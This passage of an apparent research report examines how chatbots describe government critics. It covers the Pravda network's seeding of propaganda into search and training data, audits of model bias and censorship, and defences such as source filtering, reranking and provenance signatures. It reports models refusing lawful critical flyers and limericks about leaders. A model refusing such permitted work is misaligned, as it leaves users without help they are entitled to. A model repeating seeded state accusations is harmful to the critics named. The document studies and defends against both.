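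The models' overall rejection rate was 81%, which implies that fact-checkers had covered only about three in ten of the stories. Fact-checkers are even less likely to cover an attack on a provincial journalist than these stories, which were fabrications from documented influence operations. The 17-point difference may overstate the effect of a fact-check, because fact-checkers tend to choose stories that have already spread widely, and other journalists may have written about those too.

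Still, the paper found that a single fact-check could move a model from an uncertain answer to a clear rejection. Some models repeated words from corrections published before their training ended, which suggests that they had learned from those corrections. A correction can also reach a chatbot through web search, without new training. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that chatbots had found and summarised debunks for him that existed only in Turkish. A German newspaper's correction of a false story about an exile could therefore help a reader who asks in English, if the search finds it.

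### Grooming or a lack of reliable pages

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the chatbots cited the Pravda network because little else was available, so data voids explain their results better than LLM grooming does. If the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, they reason, its sites should appear in answers to many kinds of question. Instead, all 34 answers with Pravda links were to narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to the researchers' own. Questions about the three widely debunked claims produced no Pravda links.

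NewsGuard's own staff partly agree with Alyukov and colleagues. Its co-chief executive wrote a commentary titled *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* (Crovitz), and Sadeghi blames both grooming and data voids. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the network is achieving what it set out to do.

The pattern of links cannot settle that. It is good evidence that the network has not changed what models say about Russia in general. But a network that influences chatbots through search would succeed mainly where it has few competitors, so its links would show the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues answer that a network meant to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material of every kind. However, automated copying takes so little effort that an operator need not choose between subjects, and by publishing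 on all of them the network fills many data voids, whether or not anyone planned it.

A lack of reliable pages doesn't fully explain the results either. The shortage was the same for all four chatbots, yet almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. If nearly all of the 34 answers with links were Copilot's, the network appeared in almost a third of Copilot's 104 answers. Gemini, by contrast, gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. The search engine and the developer's choice of sources also affect the results. A chatbot can also repeat a falsehood without citing the site that spread it.

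The data-void explanation is more worrying for a government's critics. Filling a data void may take only one page, while grooming on the scale of the Pravda network takes millions of articles. Reliable text about Zelenskyy is missing only on narrow points, such as whether he bought a particular villa. For a little-known dissident, it may be missing on almost any question, and censorship can make the shortage worse. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially.

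They are probably right that most users will rarely see such falsehoods, because a user has to ask a specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards have to fail. Very few people will ask a chatbot about an obscure exile, but those who do may include an editor thinking of hiring her or an official handling her asylum claim, and a single wrong answer could do her serious harm.

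## What models say and leave out about named people

An editor thinking of hiring an exiled journalist is more likely to ask a chatbot "Tell me about her" than to ask about a particular false story. Researchers have asked models open-ended questions like this about thousands of political figures, and others have tested what models refuse to say about leaders. Very little of this work covers dissidents or journalists, and what there is consists mostly of single examples.

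### Descriptions of 3,991 political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East about 3,991 people. They used whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. They first gave the model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the same model its answer, said that "someone" had written it, and asked the model to rate the writer's opinion of the person from very negative to very positive. They chose this indirect method because models asked directly for a political opinion often refuse, or change their answer depending on how the question is worded.

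The researchers then compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English, and ranked people by the difference in how favourably the two groups described them. Those whom the American models described much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those whom the Chinese models described much more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This study is the clearest evidence that descriptions of a government's critics differ with the model's origin and language.

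Buyl and colleagues' comparison changed both the language of the answers and the models' country of origin, so it can't show which matters more. When they looked at each factor separately, answers in Chinese and answers from Chinese models were both harsher on people known for opposing China. But four of the nine models that could answer in Chinese were Chinese, so each result partly reflects the other. Chinese models also differed among themselves. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to figures who favour the United States and Europe, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to those who favour China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that this is because Alibaba wants foreign users and Baidu serves the domestic market.

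A favourability score does not measure accuracy. A description of an activist could score badly because it repeats a smear or because it correctly reports a conviction. The researchers also discarded 14% of their 307,307 answers because the model had refused or its description did not match the person's Wikipedia entry, so a model's refusal to discuss a dissident does not lower that dissident's score.

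### Facts the descriptions omit

Noels and colleagues used the same collection to study refusals and omissions in 156,486 descriptions from 14 models. The models refused only 3.3% of the time overall. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about people born in China than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other rich countries, so reluctance to discuss domestic politics does not by itself indicate state control.

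Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to answer questions about Chinese figures but often left out facts that other models mentioned. An audit that counted only refusals would have rated it as fairly open.

The omission figures are less reliable than the refusal figures. Noels and colleagues counted a fact as missing only if at least 80% of the models mentioned it. Only 9 of the 57 people born in China had a fact about international crimes, such as genocide, that met this threshold, so one omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. The 57 may also include both officials and their opponents. The published rates do not separate omissions that protect the government, such as leaving a massacre out of a general's biography, from those that harm a dissident, such as leaving out their campaign against torture. Models that wrote shorter answers, such as Claude and YandexGPT, also tended to omit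 more.

Human experts can decide what an answer should contain without relying on other models. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) had specialists write a short reference text on each of 30 subjects in 15 countries. Other specialists then scored the answers of eight free chatbots from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. Answers about Egypt averaged 4.38 for factual accuracy, among the highest of any country, but the chatbots varied in how clearly they explained what makes Egyptian elections uncompetitive, including the imprisonment of specific challengers. The study covered subjects such as elections and gay rights, not individuals.

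### Favour toward leaders and belief in false claims

A model that describes someone coldly might also be more likely to accept lies about them. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with six leaders in *Do language models favor their home countries?* In March 2025, they asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral to rate each leader from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, especially in simplified Chinese, but it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi.

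The researchers then told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how much to favour a leader and asked how far they agreed with two false claims, one flattering and one hostile. The flattering claim about Vladimir Putin was that he rides bears, and the hostile one about Xi was that the army had put him under house arrest. Both models agreed more with the flattering claims when told to favour the leader more. Their agreement with the hostile claims mostly fell, but the effect was weak in GPT-4o, and in DeepSeek it was close to zero for Macron and Xi.

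The hostile claims matter more for critics, and GPT-4o's results on them are mildly reassuring. An instruction to dislike a leader did little on its own to make it accept a hostile claim about that leader. Chang and colleagues suggest that rules against abusive content may be the reason, and such rules could also protect dissidents. But the study tested only one hostile claim per leader, and fact-checkers had already examined all of them. The bias also came from an instruction, and a model told to dislike Xi may behave very differently from one that learned a bias against him from its training data.

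### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu set out the main provisions. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator before launch. Companies must also use lawful training data, and screen outputs and retrain models to prevent illegal content. Article 21 provides for penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity and data.

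These provisions do not mention dissidents, but China charges dissidents with subversion and separatism. Developers therefore have good reason to treat the names of people accused of either crime as dangerous. The regulator also polices both training data and what models output. In a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for its web crawlers, while other companies had improved their blocking of political content.

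Pan and Xu drew their 145 questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked four Chinese and five American models each question, in 100 separate conversations per model. In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models hardly ever refused. CEIAS's range of 30 to 60% for Chinese models leaves out ChatGLM.

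These gaps shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so technical weakness or a different market would not easily explain them. Training data alone would not explain them either, because the Chinese models refused only somewhat less in English than in Chinese, and the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. ChatGLM's low rate fits the idea that regulation matters, since the version tested came out before the Measures took effect. But it is only one model, and its origins in academic research might also explain its openness.

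An audit that counts every answer except an outright refusal as compliance will make a model look more open in Chinese than it is. When Liu and colleagues asked Chinese models for help with political activities, the models refused outright far more often in English than in Chinese. But 23% of their political answers in Chinese avoided the task without refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

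There is little evidence of what rule lies behind a particular answer. Chang and colleagues read DeepSeek's intermediate reasoning about Xi, which included the phrase "avoiding commentary on domestic policies", and took this as direct evidence of a guardrail. It may be, but the Oversight Board warns that models' accounts of their own behaviour are not reliable.

### The few published answers about critics

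Apart from Buyl's ranking, these studies quote or describe answers about only five named critics. Zhang Zhan is the only journalist among them.

| Critic | Model | What it did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu Xiaobo, Nobel laureate who died in Chinese detention | DeepSeek | Refused to describe him | Noels and colleagues |
| Liu Xiaobo | An unnamed Chinese model | Called him a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons | Pan and Xu |
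| Liu Xiaobo | DeepSeek, Ernie, Qwen | Gave no information about his life | Reporters Without Borders |
| Wei Jingsheng, Chinese democracy activist | An unnamed Chinese model | Said no official information in China showed that he was one | Pan and Xu |
| Zhang Zhan, jailed Chinese journalist | DeepSeek | Defended the courts without naming her | Reporters Without Borders |
| Alexei Navalny, Russian opposition leader who died in prison | GigaChat | Changed the subject when asked to judge a text about him | Buyl and colleagues |
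| Edward Snowden, American whistleblower | Jais, from the United Arab Emirates | Judged its own description of him very positive | Buyl and colleagues |

These examples show that such answers occur, but not how often. The answer about Wei is especially troubling because the model treated the state's silence as evidence against him. It then reminded the user that everyone must obey the law and protect national security.

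The false biography of Liu may be censorship or an ordinary mistake by a model trained on little text about him. Pan and Xu treat completely inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship, but the American models also gave such answers 6 to 10% of the time. Baichuan and ChatGLM were within that range at 8.3%, while DeepSeek was well above it at about 22%. Their scoring can also miss harm to a critic. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu would have passed if it mentioned her profession and her arrest, even if it also presented the accusation against her as proven.

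When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek to list China's Nobel laureates, the names of several scientists appeared on screen, but the whole answer vanished as soon as the model began to write "Liu". This suggests that a separate filter removed the answer, because the model itself had started to produce the name. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) is more systematic, comparing DeepSeek's expected answers with its actual ones. The actual answers lacked words such as "transparency" and "review". These missing words show that DeepSeek generally avoids evaluation, but they don't show which facts about a person it leaves out.

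The chatbots in the Reporters Without Borders test sometimes attacked critics as well as ignoring them. When asked about China's place in the group's press freedom index, Ernie described the group as a "Western political instrument disguised as a defender of press freedom". It also dismissed investigations of the camps in Xinjiang as rumours made up by hostile forces. Ernie was stating a government's view of its critics as fact, though these critics were organisations rather than named people, and Reporters Without Borders was reporting on its own treatment. The testers had set their location to New York, and questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same results as those in Chinese.

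### Asking for criticism of a leader

The Oversight Board tested how models handle political criticism in March 2026 by sending seven English requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that actively punish political criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). The Board chose four targets in each place and ran each request five times, collecting 13,524 answers.

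Two requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these for the restrictive places and 14% for the others. In both groups, they refused 41% of requests for opinions and nearly all requests for violent material.

The Board's counts for flyers about named leaders show how much the models differed. Each number is refusals out of five attempts:

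| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
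| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude sometimes explained a refusal by saying that it did not make such material about any political leader, but it did make flyers about Trump and Charles. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers or limericks. The rates for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models are uncertain because a table in the Board's report contradicts its text. Someone apparently swapped the rows, which doesn't affect the overall figures.

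The Board tested the underlying models through cloud services, with the services' extra content filters turned off, so people using the companies' apps may see something different. But Tang's (2026) Associated Press report, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes the results as chatbot behaviour. Several AI companies that Tang asked for a response did not immediately reply.

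The Board didn't ask for flyers attacking the same leaders' opponents, so its test can't distinguish bias toward a government from general caution. A model that refuses to criticise the Saudi crown prince is biased toward the government if it would write a leaflet against a Saudi exile, but only cautious if it would refuse that too.

### Why American models refuse

The Board could not determine why the models refused. It named training data, later alignment training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, though its results fit some explanations better than others.

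The models may have refused because they learned from news and human rights reports that Thailand imprisons people for insulting its king, and came to associate such requests with danger. In that case, text written in defence of critics would be contributing to the refusals. The refusals don't seem to come from training data that favours authoritarian rulers. State media seems to make models' answers about China more favourable to its rulers when people ask in Chinese, but the Board asked in English, and when the models did give an opinion, they were less likely to say that a restrictive government deserved support.

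Legal caution is another possible explanation, but a rule to respect local law would not have produced two of the results. Most of the developers do tell their users to obey local laws, and Gemini cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. But Gemini and Llama wrote every flyer about Erdoğan, even though the Board chose Turkey because it enforces laws against political criticism. Taiwan does not enforce such laws, but Claude Sonnet refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places.

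Safety rules meant to protect users would explain more of the evidence. Most models refused to write flyers, which people might hand out at a protest, more often than limericks. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the advice, but the experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion without relying on them.

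In that experiment, which changed only where a lawful political activity took place, Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented cities. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but not with the same petition in China. American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy.

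The American models almost never refused to help someone express an opinion. They refused 15% of requests to organise people, and refused more often when the organising was against the government, which is also when it would be most dangerous for the user. Chinese models refused 42% of requests that only criticised a government, without organising anyone. They did not refuse because they confused criticism with organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them only to classify the requests, the three models that never refused the task correctly classified such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time.

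The American refusals therefore most likely come from caution learned in safety training, triggered by what the models have learned about particular countries. The Board leans toward a similar explanation, with weak associations from training data and stronger effects from later training. Taiwan is harder to explain, since writing a flyer about its president puts nobody in obvious danger. Claude may have learned to treat anything about Taiwan as contentious.

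A small change to the Board's request would test this explanation. The Board warns that a protester in Brisbane might get less help in criticising China or Saudi Arabia. But its flyer request began "There is a protest in", followed by the country's name, and didn't say the user was in Australia. Researchers could repeat it with a protest outside the Thai embassy in Canberra. If refusals fell sharply, concern for the safety of critics in Thailand would probably explain the original refusals. If they didn't, that explanation would be weak, and the case for legal caution or deference would be stronger.

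### An audit of critics

Existing methods would be enough to audit how often chatbots repeat a government's accusation against a critic as fact. The audit could be about the size of the Oversight Board's test.

The researchers would begin with perhaps 100 critics from several countries, including democracies, and match each with a supporter of the same government. Each pair should have similar jobs and a similar amount of text about them online, because models have less information about obscure people whatever their politics. The researchers should take names from court records, official registers and press freedom groups' lists of prisoners, as well as Wikipedia. Some of the critics should have convictions from independent courts, because otherwise a chatbot that dismissed every accusation would get a perfect score.

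For each person, country specialists would list the main facts and every serious accusation, with its source and any ruling for or against it. Supporters would need accusations too, for instance from foreign governments that have imposed sanctions on them. As in the study by Dragomir and colleagues, different specialists should score the answers, preferably without knowing which chatbot wrote them. They would record whether an answer:

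- stated the accusation as fact;
- attributed it to whoever made it;
- mentioned a denial or a contrary ruling;
- left out the accusation or the person's main work;
- refused or avoided the question.

The testers would ask about everyone in the country's main language, in English, and in a third language that neither government controls. They would word the request neutrally, since a leading question makes errors more likely. They would run it with web search on and off. An accusation that appears only with search on probably comes from a retrieved page, which the testers can look for among the citations. One that appears with search off must come from the model. With 200 people, three languages, both search settings, five chatbots and three repetitions, the audit would produce 18,000 answers.

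The main result could be a difference between differences:

D = (C_national − C_English) − (S_national − S_English),

where C and S are the shares of accusations that answers state as fact about critics and supporters. Suppose the share for critics is 30% in the national language and 12% in English, and for supporters 14% and 10%. D is then 18 − 4 = 14 percentage points. Subtracting the supporters' figures removes any general tendency of the model to be careless about attribution in that language. What remains could still reflect hostile public opinion as well as state text.

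Repeating questions makes each person's result steadier but does not increase the number of people sampled. With 100 critics, a rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the audit could detect large differences but not small ones, and results for a single country would be rough.

A public table of unproven accusations against little-known people would be new text for crawlers to copy and chatbots to find. The researchers could instead publish the rates and scoring rules, and share the names and answers only with other researchers and the developers who have to fix the errors.

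## Filtering, weighting and labelling sources

An audit can show that a chatbot states accusations as fact, but not how to stop it. Before training, the developer can remove text from state sources or record where each page came from. When someone asks a question, the developer can have the system rank the sources it finds and say who is accusing whom. Publishers can digitally sign their work so that software can check where it came from. Researchers have tested several of these measures, but rarely on accusations against individuals.

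### Filtering by website and by topic

When the Latvian language technology company Tilde built TildeOpen, it knew of no earlier developer that had tried to filter out state propaganda. The model has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. Its training text came mostly from existing web collections, including CulturaX and FineWeb 2, which Tilde had to clean.

*TildeOpen LLM* describes a web address filter, applied to every language, that removed outlets under EU sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, and the Pravda network. Tilde's staff still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They sorted that text into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT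 subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The topic filter was meant to address the legal pressure on Russian writers, which applies whoever owns the website. People who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine, for example, can face up to 15 years in prison, and a list of propaganda sites can't correct for that. But deleting what people did publish doesn't restore what they were afraid to write, and the method groups documents by vocabulary rather than opinion. An exiled newspaper's report from the front uses many of the same words as a state agency's, so the filter probably deleted both. If a Russian journalist writes mainly about the war, the filter could remove her articles as well as the accusations against her.

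Tilde's best answer is that the model can still learn about these subjects from languages in which people argue about them freely. This works for the war and for an internationally known journalist, but not for someone mentioned only on Russian-language sites.

Nobody has measured how the filters affected the model's answers. Training a second version without them would have cost too much, and Tilde ran no tests for political bias. It warns that the model may still produce Russian propaganda, and that the strict filtering may have removed social and cultural nuance, such as that found in forums.

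Tilde also removed repeated paragraphs, which helps when the same ministry statement appears in otherwise different articles. It used a program called Onion, which breaks each paragraph into overlapping five-word sequences and marks the paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of them have appeared before. A lightly edited copy can escape removal. For example, a 44-word paragraph contains 40 such sequences, and changing four well-spaced words alters 20 of them. Exactly half have then appeared before, so the paragraph stays. Tilde did not run the program on its English text because there was too much of it.

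### State text on ordinary websites

Blocking known state websites leaves most copies of state text in the training data, since only 12% of the documents in CulturaX that matched Chinese state text came from such sites. In the earlier example, 240 pages accuse a journalist and 60 do not. If 12% of the 240 are on blocked sites, the developer removes 29 pages, and the share of pages that accuse the journalist falls only from 80% to 78% (211 of 271).

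Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested a blocklist that merged four public lists of propaganda sites. In January 2024 they collected search results in nine languages for 20 pro-Kremlin claims, such as the claim that sanctions mainly hurt Europe. Trained coders read 2,183 of the pages and judged that 388 supported the claim in question. The blocklist caught only 35% of these, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the claim. More than two thirds of the pages it missed were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

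Judging each page by its content works better, but not well enough to delete pages automatically. GPT-5.4, the best model on the English text, found 69% of the pages that supported a claim, and 73% of the pages it flagged did support one. Smaller models often mistook a page about a claim for a page that endorsed it. In a filter for training data, that mistake would be especially bad for a government's critics, because an article that clears someone of an accusation has to describe the accusation.

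Even a perfect detector of pro-Kremlin claims would delete work by people who honestly agree with Moscow on some point. One page that the blocklist missed was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions were failing to hurt Russia and were hurting Europe instead. The writer may have reached that view independently, but the detector would still delete the column. Accusations against a person are a little easier to handle, because a filter could look for a specific charge and check whether the page gives evidence for it. The test doesn't show how well that would work, because its 20 claims concerned countries, armies and media.

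### Training on text that carries its source

A developer can keep a state agency's articles in the training data and put the publisher's web address in front of every page. The model then learns what kind of text follows each address. It could learn, for example, that Chinese state outlets call Dolkun Isa a terrorist and that most other publishers do not. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes such a method, which leaves out the addresses in a final phase of training so that the finished model also works without them. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the addresses help mainly by grouping pages from the same source. A developer can also put a suitable address in front of a question to steer the answer away from the government's version or toward it.

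Labelling training text with its source can also make training more efficient, which gives developers a reason to try it unrelated to propaganda. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with web addresses did as well across nine tasks as one trained on 100 billion tokens without them. Labels for a page's quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that such labels helped when they were detailed, but not when they were coarse. A model may therefore learn less from a tag that reads only "state media" than from the name of the outlet.

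*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars to show that training with tags makes a model worse at inferring unstated context from a short prompt, though better at it with a longer one. This matters for questions about people, which can be as short as "Who is she?"

A source label shows who published a claim, but not whether the claim is reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) marked training text with arbitrary tags, one of which accompanied useful information. In later training, the models learned more from new text with that tag. This is encouraging, but a model could also learn to trust a state news agency's tag because the agency reports football results accurately, and then accept its accusations against the government's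 critics.

Tags might also let a model name the source of something it learned in training. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3 that produces a source tag with each answer. The tags were right about 96% of the time across five datasets. The task was fairly easy, because the datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and weapons. A small separate classifier scored 98%. A ministry and the newspapers that copy it would be much harder to tell apart, because they write about the same person in nearly the same words.

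Tracing a claim to its source is even harder without tags. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and looked for the article behind each answer. Their best method ranked the correct article among the top ten candidates 52% of the time. A real training set can contain hundreds of millions of pages. Outsiders can't attempt such a search on most commercial models because developers do not fully disclose their training data (*Tracing the Data Trail*, 2026).

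### Ranking and counting sources in a search

When a chatbot searches the web, it knows where each page came from and can use that information straight away. An ordinary retrieval system ranks pages by how closely they match the question. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a deliberately simple change, which multiplies that match by an estimate of the publisher's reliability:

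score = similarity(question, page) × reliability(publisher).

Suppose a planted article headlined "Who funds her?" has a similarity of 0.9, and a newspaper profile of the journalist has 0.6. If the planted site's reliability is 0.4 and the newspaper's is 0.8, multiplying similarity by reliability gives the article 0.36 and the profile 0.48, so the profile now ranks above the planted article.

A single reliability score for each publisher is too crude for official accusations, since a ministry can be reliable about who is on its register but not about why they are there. A new website run by three exiles has no track record, so it would probably start with a low score, even if it had the best information about one of its own reporters. Models already tend to favour government sources over private individuals, and a badly chosen score would add to that. Scoring each publisher separately for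 each type of claim would be better, though it takes more work and someone has to check past accusations.

Ranking still lets one page decide the answer if it comes first. A more robust system draws an answer from each source separately and then takes a vote. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) proposes a weighted version, in which more reliable sources have more votes, and its experiments found that this combined sources of differing quality well. For a yes-or-no question on which the sources judge independently, and where neither answer is more likely beforehand, the best weight for a source that is right with probability p is

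w = log(p / (1 − p)).

With natural logarithms, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. It takes six of the weaker sources to outvote the stronger one. This assumes that the sources are independent. If the six are copies of one article, they contain no more evidence than the original and should share a single weight of 0.41.

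A program can merge pages with nearly identical text, but rewording defeats this, just as it defeats the removal of duplicates from training data. Ownership is a better guide where publishers disclose it. Every Clock Tower X site has a notice naming the firm and the State of Israel, so software could treat all of them as one publisher. For official accusations, the system also has to work out who first made the claim. If six unconnected newspapers report that the police call a man a terrorist, they are six sources for the police statement, but the police are the only source for the accusation itself.

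Voting has another weakness when the person is obscure. If ten pages mention a provincial journalist and two say she took foreign money, the charge wins by two votes to none when the other eight don't address it. A developer could require, say, three independent publishers to report a criminal accusation before the chatbot states it as fact. The chatbot then couldn't state a true accusation as fact if only one newspaper had uncovered it, but it could still report the story and name the newspaper.

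One way to seek independence from any single government is to combine the outlets of rival governments, which Li and colleagues tried in their experiment on disputed territories. When the models drew on the state media of every country that claimed a territory, their answers agreed more across languages than when they used only the outlets of the country associated with the question's language. But the pooled media also gave the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact. Retrieving from Wikipedia instead improved agreement with it in seven of eight comparisons, as expected when the source is also the standard. Pooling is even less useful for a dissident whom only one government opposes, because other states' outlets may not have written about him.

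### Making the chatbot say who accuses

Attributing an accusation to its source depends less on sorting sources correctly than filtering or ranking does, because it is accurate to say who made the accusation even if the accusation is false. Developers can teach models to do this as a general habit in post-training.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, comes close to requiring this kind of labelling. On sensitive subjects, the model should avoid subjective terms "unless quoting directly or citing specific sources", should not steer users by emphasising or leaving out particular viewpoints, and should never avoid a topic just because it is controversial. In the example, which is a question about Tiananmen Square, the approved answer describes the massacre and adds that China still censors discussion of it, while a tourist-style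 description of the square counts as a violation. An answer about a banned writer could likewise tell the reader that censorship has removed much of what people wrote about him.

Other parts of the document could cause problems. On factual questions, the model should rely on "evidence-based information from reliable sources", but the passage gives no guidance on whether a ministry is reliable about its opponents. When people disagree, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. These criteria can conflict, since an accusation repeated on hundreds of Chinese websites may look widely accepted but have no evidence behind it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also change the default viewpoint, so the same model could attribute an accusation to its source in ChatGPT and present it as fact in another company's app.

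According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". This is relevant to questions such as "Why did she take foreign money?", where a good answer begins by saying that nobody has shown she did. OpenAI describes the document as an outline of intended behaviour, so it is evidence of the company's aims, but only tests can show how often its models comply.

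Attribution can be overdone. If every answer about a little-known woman begins with what the police say about her, readers will remember the charge, however carefully the chatbot words it. The answer also has to give due weight to her work and her denial, and leave out trivial accusations.

### What a signature proves

A chatbot that attributes a statement to a ministry should be sure that the ministry made it. The main technical standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The standard, best known for its use with pictures and video, attaches a signed record called a content credential to a file. This record can include who made the file, when, with what tools and how they edited it.

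To sign a file, software first computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the content. The signer then uses a secret key to sign the hash together with the record. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signature with the signer's public key, which comes in a certificate from an organisation that vouches for the signer's identity. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the certificate's holder signed this content and nobody has changed it since. The signer may be a camera maker or a software company rather than a newspaper, so the recipient also has to check whose certificate it is.

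The check does not cover whether the content is true:

| What someone receives | Result of the check | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry's signed video calling a reporter a terrorist | Passes | The ministry published the accusation |
| The same video after someone has edited the sound | Fails | The file is not what the ministry signed |
| A fake newspaper's report, signed with its own certificate | Passes | The certificate's holder published the report |
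| A forged clip with a real broadcaster's logo and no signature | Nothing to check | Suspicious only if the broadcaster signs everything |
| An exile's unsigned account of her arrest | Nothing to check | Nothing about whether she is telling the truth |

An accusation that really comes from a government ministry will therefore pass a signature check. The ministry has the staff and software to sign it, and no reason to hide its name. An exile may have good reason not to sign anything, because a signed record could reveal who filmed a protest, or where. If a chatbot treated signed content as more believable, it would favour the government over the people it accuses.

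Signatures would help most against forgery. Russian operations have faked reports by the Romanian channel Digi24 and the French magazine *Le Point*, and such fakes would be easier to expose if those outlets signed all their work and readers' software looked for the signature. This would also help people falsely quoted in forged interviews. But many websites strip the signature when a user uploads a file. People who copy a paragraph into a new article usually leave the signature behind, as do crawlers that save only a page's text. To use signatures in training, a developer would have to check them before extracting the text and store the result as a source tag.

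### What goes missing with the propaganda

Excluding state outlets from training data also removes the election results and weather warnings they publish. The model may be unable to tell a journalist that she is on a wanted list, which she would want to know before travelling. The best solution is for a chatbot to look up such facts when someone asks, since they change often. It can then find on a government website that the journalist is listed, without having been trained on the government's claims that she deserves to be.

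A developer can also keep state pages in the training data but use them less often. If all 240 pages that accuse the journalist were on known state sites, and the model saw each of them a tenth as often as other pages, they would count as

0.1 × 240 / (0.1 × 240 + 60) = 24/84 ≈ 29%

of the text about her, down from 80%. The weather reports on those sites would lose weight too, but thousands of other pages teach a model how to describe the weather. This depends on recognising the sites, and the same developer could do nothing about copies elsewhere.

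Small languages have less text to spare. According to Li and colleagues, controlled outlets supply about 10% of the Uyghur pages in their data and 6% of the Khmer pages. A developer who deleted these pages would lose much edited prose, which is valuable where the rest of the web is mostly poor machine translation. Repeating other text can make up the quantity. Tilde used documents in smaller languages up to 2.5 times, which turned 9.8 billion Latvian tokens into 22.9 billion. To replace the deleted Uyghur pages, a developer would need to repeat only about a ninth of the others. But repetition adds no new facts, and it gives the model another chance to learn any accusation that got past the filter. Paying for new text, such as translated books or the archives of exile newspapers, would be slower but better.

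### Who draws up the list

Li and colleagues used the State Media Monitor database to decide which outlets to count as state-controlled. The database sorts outlets into seven categories, from state-controlled to independent public media, based on funding, ownership and governance, and editorial control. The researchers merged the three least independent categories into a single "controlled" group.

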